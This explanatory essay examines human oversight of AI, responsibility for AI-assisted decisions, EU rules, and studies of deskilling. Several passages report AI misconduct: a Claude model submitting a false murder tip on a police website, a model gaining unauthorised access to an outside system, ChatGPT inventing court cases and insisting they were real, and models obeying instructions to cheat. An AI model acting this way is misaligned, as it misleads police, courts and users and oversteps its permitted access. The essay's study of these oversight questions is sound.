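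They say less about handing the checks to another AI system. They recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement, and mention "guardian agents" that could watch for signs that oversight is failing. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, a classifier is already much better than a person at stopping dangerous commands, and the case for having people approve commands one by one is weak. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment gives reason to doubt that they will do this well unless they have few such reviews and enough time for them.

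### A tip to the police

All of this assumes that someone is watching, or at least reading the report. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

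The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out about the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases Anthropic found had minimal real-world impact.

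The delay is easy to understand. Because the model made up its own tasks, nobody had asked for a tip or was expecting one. A submitted form can look like a completed task, so there may have been no error message to investigate. The spam filter kept the tip from detectives, who might otherwise have complained. Someone at Anthropic was presumably in charge of the job, but would have learned of the tip only by looking for it.

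Looking for such things is a huge task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for a different kind of incident, after the company discovered in August that a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading just the flagged transcripts, at a minute each, would have taken one person more than 70 years of full-time work.

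Making an agent stop only before irreversible actions would be much easier. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its platform for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking permission for those alone would mean about one request for every 125 tool calls, which is few enough for a person to read. In Philadelphia, though, this would have worked only if the system had recognised that submitting a web form was irreversible and someone had been there to refuse.

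## Keeping responsibility for decisions made with AI

No person decided to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. The physician does make a decision, but responsibility can still be unclear. Suppose she accepts the suggestion that the patch is harmless, and eight months later another doctor diagnoses melanoma. When the patient asks who is responsible, he could mean four different things.

| Sense | The question | In this case |
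|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose actions contributed to the harm? | The physician's, the developer's, and those of whoever bought the system |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | The physician, if she could and should have known better |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face a penalty? | It depends on the law, and may be someone who did nothing wrong |
| Accountability | Who owes him an explanation? | The physician at least, even if she made no mistake |

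*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI and law, distinguishes causing harm from deserving blame for it. In its example, a scientist carrying a tube of poison stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, and her colleagues die. She caused their deaths but doesn't deserve blame for them, though she would if she had dropped the tube on purpose. The chapter also describes role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a position, such as a physician's duty to examine her patients properly.

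*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as "an obligation to explain and to justify [one's] conduct". A person can have this obligation without having made a mistake.

### Knowledge and control

Most accounts of moral responsibility require knowledge and control. Matthias's version, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), requires that a person know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives.

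AI makes both conditions harder to meet. The physician knows the system is sometimes wrong, but not that it is wrong about this patient, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. She formally has full control because she can always order a biopsy, but she may have a minute per patient and a manager who counts unnecessary biopsies. Someone supervising an AI agent may learn what it did only after it has sent the messages.

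But ignorance doesn't always excuse the physician. The handbook chapter points out that a driver who runs a red light is responsible for the accident even if she had never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. If the developer had warned that the system performs badly without a photograph, and the physician never read the warning, she is responsible for the same reason.

### The responsibility gap

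Matthias starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and the operator who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn upset this division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower, leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this. The operator didn't control it either. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap: nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to be justly held responsible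 for them. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is close to the physician's case. A system diagnoses lung cancer from images of biopsied cells. Its programmers have made it lean towards false alarms because these are less dangerous than missed cancers. Matthias thinks that if it wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, the programmers still did the best they could. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he rejects this because the system is meant for places with no senior pathologist.

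The physician is such an expert, so by Matthias's account she could close the gap. To do that, she would have to verify the diagnosis rather than just sign it.

Unlike Matthias's lift, a current chatbot usually runs on a model that stays the same between versions. His argument still applies, because it requires only that nobody can predict what the machine will do, and nobody can predict which of the physician's questions a chatbot will get wrong.

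### The case against a gap

The handbook chapter argues that a lack of control does not create a responsibility gap. If a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk when she chose to drive, even though she had no control during the seizure. It applies the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car, who can't know when it will hit someone but knows that such cars sometimes do. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

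This works better for accountability than for blame. The driver exposes the cyclist to a danger he would not otherwise have faced. A physician who relies on a system that is right more often than she is makes her patients safer on average, even though she too can foresee that it will sometimes fail. Both should answer for their choice, but it would be odd to blame them equally. Foreseeing that errors happen doesn't settle whether the physician deserves blame, which depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the system for this patient.

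Her case may also involve too many responsible people rather than none. The chapter describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but that doesn't mean nobody deserves any.

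The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap might not matter much, because a programmer can stop the error from recurring without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a victim even if there is no culprit. This argument leaves out compensation, which many victims need and which the law can provide without settling who deserves blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some forms of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention. A 2024 EU directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software without proof of fault, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it has to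 be.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have readily held someone responsible when a lawyer files citations that an AI system made up. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. When he asked it whether one of them was real, it answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without looking the cases up.

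In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Standing by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed counted heavily against the lawyers.

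Schwartz said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Like the red-light driver's excuse, this doesn't clear him of responsibility, because he had complete control over what he filed and could have looked up each case in a legal database within minutes.

Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three in this case and removed them from it. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two had put their names on filings without checking the citations. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court cases involving AI fabrications. Sanctions haven't ended the practice, though nobody knows how common it would be without them.

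These cases are easy because a quick search can settle whether a cited decision exists. The physician has no database that can confirm whether this patch is melanoma.

### Does being answerable make people careful?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether people make fewer errors with an automated aid when they expect to account for their work. Participants did simulated tasks with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both commission and omission.

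That result doesn't fully extend to professionals. When Mosier and colleagues studied pilots in glass cockpits, telling the pilots that they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Sterz and colleagues share the worry that requiring people to report when they override an AI system discourages them from overriding it. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses should therefore ask physicians for their reasons in a sample of all cases, including those where they agreed with the system.

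Handing a task to a machine can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, people reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie.

| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who stayed honest |
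|---|---|
| The person | About 95% |
| A machine following rules the person wrote | About 75% |
| A machine given a goal between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

Someone who delegates a task to a machine by writing rules has to write down the lie if she wants it to cheat, whereas someone who sets a goal only has to turn a dial towards profit and the machine can do the lying. When people gave explicit instructions to cheat, language models mostly obeyed, while many human assistants refused. Those models are now old, and only a small bonus was at stake. But people often give AI agents goals, and a hospital that tells a billing agent to "maximise revenue" is delegating by goal, the vaguest of these methods.

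### Blame without control

People can also feel responsible, or take the blame, for something they couldn't have prevented. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available, or only four, two or one, and greyed out the rest. The right action was always available, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash.

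People with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six options. Those three groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The researchers conclude that people felt responsible when they had a meaningful choice.

Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last round, yet people given six options felt more responsible for it than people given one. Earlier crashes may explain part of this, because people who had a choice also chose worse. Still, the appearance of a choice may be enough to make someone feel responsible. Faas and colleagues worry that designers could offer "pseudo-choices" that can't change the outcome. Their participants had one such choice, rejecting every action, and used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

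*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how other people can blame the nearest human operator when a complex automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, a network of ethnographers that hosted a session by Elish, says this may happen accidentally or intentionally.

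*Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about her idea, applies it to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

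Vasquez was partly to blame, but Uber had assigned her to watch for hours while little happened. People do this badly, as Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier. Elish's idea is most useful for mixed cases like this, where the operator did something wrong but still takes more than her share of the blame.

Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether a comparable colleague with the same information and time would have done the same. If most dermatologists would also have accepted the system's answer, blaming the one who did won't protect the next patient. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists did badly when the supposed AI was wrong. A hospital that disciplined each of them would be treating a fault in how the work was set up as a series of personal failings.

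### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what it would take for people to remain responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments wanted people to keep control over the use of force but had no detailed account of what that meant. Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, since her task might be to press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

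They set two necessary conditions, which they adapt from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** people can trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation, who properly understands what the system can do and her own moral role in using it.

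In the physician's case, both are in doubt. The recent change of colour is relevant, but the system can't respond to it if nobody has entered it. She also considers a missed melanoma far worse than a needless biopsy. If the developer tuned the system only for overall accuracy, it treats the two mistakes as equal and so doesn't track her reasons.

Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. The physician understands melanoma but not how the system fails, the developer understands the system but has never met the patient, and the manager who bought it may understand neither. Tracing doesn't require the physician to understand everything, so a hospital could satisfy it by appointing someone who knows how the system fails and has the power to restrict its use.

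### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues base their conditions for risk-reducing oversight on the conditions for responsibility. They require the overseer to have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They hold that the first three make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

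They then compare these conditions with the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations using these systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Condition | What the physician needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | To be able to reject the suggestion and order a biopsy | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system |
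| Epistemic access | To know what the system wasn't told and where it tends to fail | Overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output |
| Self-control | To be alert and free to act on her decision | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and can decide not to use the system |
| Fitting intentions | To care more about catching errors than about clearing the waiting room | Almost nothing directly, though fines give companies a reason to comply |

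Sterz and colleagues' definition makes sufficient knowledge a condition of responsibility. Read literally, it means LoDuca wasn't responsible for filing invented cases, because he didn't know they were invented. The handbook chapter's rule about what a person should have known handles this situation better. The definition makes more sense as a list of what an employer owes an overseer before relying on her.

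The table also omits that Article 14 mainly obliges the companies that build these systems, which matters for the physician. The article requires that overseers be able to do certain things, but a person with all of those abilities can still approve everything without checking it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

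### Not before December 2027

These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
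|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations now have to take measures that support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff are sufficiently AI-literate.

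If the physician worked in the EU and used a diagnostic system sold as a medical device, Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to it until August 2028. If she typed the description into a general chatbot not offered for diagnosis, Article 14 might never apply, although the patient would face the same risk.

### Spreading oversight across a hospital

A physician can correct an AI system's answer for one patient, but she can't see how the system performs across thousands. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers.

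| Layer | What people watch | How they might intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, before they do harm | The physician rejects the suggestion and orders a biopsy |
| Systemic | Patterns over days, weeks or many patients | A safety officer finds that the system misses recently changed patches, and a developer retrains it |
| Compliance | Legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining |

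The layers help only if the people in them share information. If the physician overrides the system and tells nobody, the safety officer can't detect patterns. Dividing the work can also leave everyone assuming that someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two people with the formal title of overseer when they applied their framework to a hiring system.

They also describe three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, for example when it reports that a photograph is too blurred to read. In error detection, the person has to notice a wrong answer without a warning from the system. In synergy, the person also has to leave the system's correct answers unchanged.

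A hospital should decide whether it expects a clinician to take over when the AI system announces a problem or to achieve synergy with the system, because that determines what it can fairly blame her for. The first expectation is reasonable. Synergy requires her to know when a system that is usually better than she is has gone wrong, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses, people on average fell short of that.

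### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. People mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies describe, but the policies reassure the public, so an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person has the final say. When the algorithm fails, the blame falls on that person instead of on the officials who chose it.

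Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. It would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators in some studies did catch automated errors. They argue that it is premature to dismiss oversight before defining when it works. Gaube and colleagues share the worry about merely symbolic oversight. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and no longer relying on a single person at the screen.

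Neither reply disputes that much of the oversight people now practise is ineffective. They differ from Green mainly on what an organisation must show in advance. Green has the better argument on that point, because a regulator could go through the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, find a stop button, a training course and a job description, and still not know whether anyone catches errors.

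Organisations can directly measure how often overseers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did with its testers, who missed most of them. Requiring overseers to pass such a test would reveal where oversight rarely catches errors. Green's objection would then be much weaker, though the test can't show that the agency should be using the algorithm at all.

### Reasons for the patient

All these arrangements concern the people who operate AI systems. People who receive an unfavorable decision need to know the reasons for it, and they need someone with the power to change it.

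Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the people affected can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation can't avoid these rules by having a clerk approve every automated decision, because token involvement doesn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

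In February 2025 the same court ruled on how much explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

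Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. Anyone the decision seriously affects can ask the organisation what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But this right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The right would help a rejected job applicant more than the physician's patient, because most diagnostic devices fall under Annex I.

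The patient can still ask the physician for an explanation, which she owes him as his doctor. If she answers only that the system classified the patch as harmless, she has told him what happened but given no reason for relying on the system. She has to explain why she relied on it in his case: what she saw on his back, what she knew about the system's record with such patches, and why she didn't take a biopsy. If he had told her about the change of colour, she also has to explain why that didn't change her mind. She doesn't have to explain how the system reached its answer.

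## How the capacities change with regular use

The physician can explain her decision to the patient only if she can still judge a patch for herself. After a year of using the system every day, she may be worse at judging patches. Four different things could happen, and each takes a different kind of study to detect, though people often treat them as a single worry.

| Effect | What it would mean in dermatology | What could show it |
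|---|---|---|
| Less effort during a task | The physician looks at a patch more briefly because the system has already classified it | A measure of effort while people work with and without AI |
| Less learned from a task | She sees a rare growth with the system's help and doesn't remember its signs | Random assignment to AI or no AI, then a test without AI |
| Decline of a skill once held | She used to recognise early melanoma alone and now misses more of it | Tests without AI before and after months of regular use, and a comparison group that never had it |
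| A skill never acquired | A trainee who has always had the system never learns to recognise melanoma | Tests of trainees over several years, some of whom trained without AI |

Less effort doesn't have to lead to any of the other three. Most tools are meant to save effort, and the physician may put the effort she saves into a harder case.

Much of the weaker evidence concerns effort alone. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. In a 2026 survey of 299 STEM students, those who routinely used AI reported less engagement with their coursework. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither can establish whether AI reduced effort or people who wanted to make less effort used more AI.

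In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the least engagement, which is to be expected when a machine does part of the writing. This doesn't show whether they became less able to write without it. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched between writing with and without ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence about lasting effects.

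### Ten minutes of help

The largest randomised experiments measured what people did just after losing AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes. Some participants could use GPT-5 while working on a series of problems, and could get the answer to a problem by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

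| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they used a pretest without AI instead, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

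In each experiment, skipped problems account for about half of the shortfall and wrong answers for the rest. Ten minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions, so little of the shortfall can come from a decline in skill. Practising alone on the same problems would have helped the other group. The people who lost the AI may also have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

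Results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways.

### Learning a new library

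Testing whether people learn less is easier with material they have never seen. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 experienced Python programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

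Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%, but calls it 17%. By either figure, the gap was large and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them. Checking AI-written code also takes debugging skill, so the loss is directly relevant to verification.

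Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the people who had AI and sorted them into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
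| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI. The 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. Each pattern had only two to seven people, so its score means little on its own, and the gap may exist because better programmers ask better questions. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that using AI must reduce learning.

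Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied the same question by varying the price of help. They gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. For 20 minutes, one group could buy AI hints at a low price, another could buy them at a higher price, and a third had no hints. All three groups then worked without hints.

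All three groups got faster, by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap ones. The differences between groups may have been due to chance, and final accuracy was about the same in all three. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more. The number of hints made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for that and for initial ability.

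People who had bought hints also did worse alone later than their results with AI suggested. A hospital therefore can't infer a physician's own skill from how well she does with the system.

### Four weeks of fake news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study presented at the CHI conference in 2026, examined repeated use by following 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

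With the chatbot, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. The figure that made the news was a fall of 15.3 points in unaided accuracy between the last test of the first session and the last test of the third. People took both tests just after talking to the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes the fall as a decline from before the study started.

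The test at the start of each session measures lasting skill better, because it came two weeks after the last conversation. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. This is fairly good evidence that people learned little that lasted, which is the claim in the paper's full title, but weak evidence that they lost a skill.

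The steeper fall at the end of sessions is still unexplained, and it came almost entirely from fake items. If people had only become more willing to call everything real, they would have done better on the real items, but they didn't. They may have relied on the chatbot instead of being suspicious themselves, or been tired or bored by the end of a third 40-minute session. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, which could have settled the question.

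The researchers also asked whether some conversations taught people more than others. They used a language model to label each conversation with up to 21 strategies, such as asking guiding questions or pointing out flaws in an image. Guiding questions correlated with better detection of fakes afterwards (0.29), but accuracy during the conversation was the same or slightly lower.

The evidence for that advice is weak. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy *before* the conversations (0.46). The researchers interpret this as learning between sessions, but the chatbot may have asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. The published percentages imply that 40 of 48 cases included guiding questions, so the comparison depends on the other eight. Asking people how confident they were, which also seems like good coaching, correlated with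 worse detection afterwards (−0.42).

People's own reports also don't settle how regular use changes these capacities. The researchers used participants' written comments to sort them into five types, including "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers". They illustrate both types with the same comments from one participant, who wrote of being "fairly passive".

### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to help spot adenomas. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations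 without it.

The study covers 19 doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. It compares their unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the tool, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the tool, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

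The six-point fall in the unaided rate is unlikely to be chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The fall matters to patients because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. The bottom row shows that even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be chance. If it isn't, either the doctors' own skill fell so far that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something else changed.

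Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment didn't account for, and busier doctors may have examined each patient faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could strongly affect how much they found.

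The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and among the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. The rate fell most at the centres where it had started highest, which would also happen if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to change for reasons unrelated to AI, because the skills of such experienced doctors rarely change much in a few months. The same argument makes it less likely that AI eroded their skills. Their explanation is that doctors who are used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the study found a loss of effort or attention, which a hospital could restore more quickly than a lost skill.

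*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of deskilling from medical AI and calls this one an early signal. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without the tool for a year, so that any change in patients or workload would affect both groups.

### The trainee who never learned

Those 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the tool existed. A trainee who starts with the tool may never learn to find them, and nobody would see a decline because there would be no earlier skill to compare with. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 article on medical education that calls this "never-skilling".

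None of the studies so far can show this, because doing so would take years and a comparison group that trained without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the problem is partly with the available records, because employers and AI companies can easily see how people use skills they already have, but far less easily whether new people are acquiring them. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

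Competitive programming is one field where records do exist. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Song Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao matched them with the entrants of two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise competitors in person. Two people can produce the same AI-assisted work on the practice site even if only one of them has learned to program. Yao concludes that the patterns are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it in place of practice. Yao didn't assign anyone to either way of working, so this is an interpretation of the records, but it supports the case for testing trainees without AI.

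### When AI helps people learn

Some uses of AI improve learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than in class. The tutor took them through problems step by step, while the assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments gave the answer on request.

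Bastani and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that high-school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later did worse without it, and that a version designed as a tutor partly reduced this harm. Wu and colleagues mention a chess study in which the effect depended on whether the AI told players what to do or only directed their attention.

The difference seems to be whether the person still does the part of the task that teaches the skill. A physician could do this by writing down her own diagnosis first and then asking her AI system which signs she missed. She would learn something from most patients, although each consultation would take longer.

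### Skills that can lapse

Even a real loss of skill may not matter. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Kai Yao (2026) points out that most people no longer grind grain, navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. Yao separates three claims that people often treat as one: that a task is unnecessary, that a technique is less worth teaching, and that what people learned by practising it no longer matters. The third doesn't follow from the other two. A physician can stop calculating risk scores by hand but still needs to notice when a score is implausible.

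A skill can safely lapse if enough other people keep it, or if the tool is reliable and nobody will need the skill when the tool fails. Finding adenomas isn't such a skill yet. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor's skill in examining the bowel affects the result even when the tool is on.

Yao worries less about people losing particular skills than about what he calls capacity dissolution, in which people still get good results from AI but fewer and fewer of them can explain, challenge or repair those results. So that his argument doesn't depend on the faults of today's systems, he imagines an AI that performs every task perfectly once someone has specified the goal. He argues that even then people would need five capacities.

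| Capacity | What it could mean in a clinic |
|---|---|
| Setting ends | Staff can ask whether the system should aim for fewer needless biopsies or fewer missed melanomas |
| Giving reasons | The physician can say why she relied on a suggestion |
| Contesting | The patient can challenge the diagnosis and get something done about it |
| Refusing and revising | The clinic can stop using the system and still treat people |
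| Taking part | Trainees and senior doctors still work through hard cases together |

His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure whether any of these capacities is declining. He does answer the common reply that better AI will solve the problem. A more accurate system wouldn't settle the choice between needless biopsies and missed melanomas, because that choice isn't a technical error. But he doesn't establish how much practice these capacities need or which exercises build them. A medical school that drops an exercise because AI can do it would still have to find out what students learned from it.

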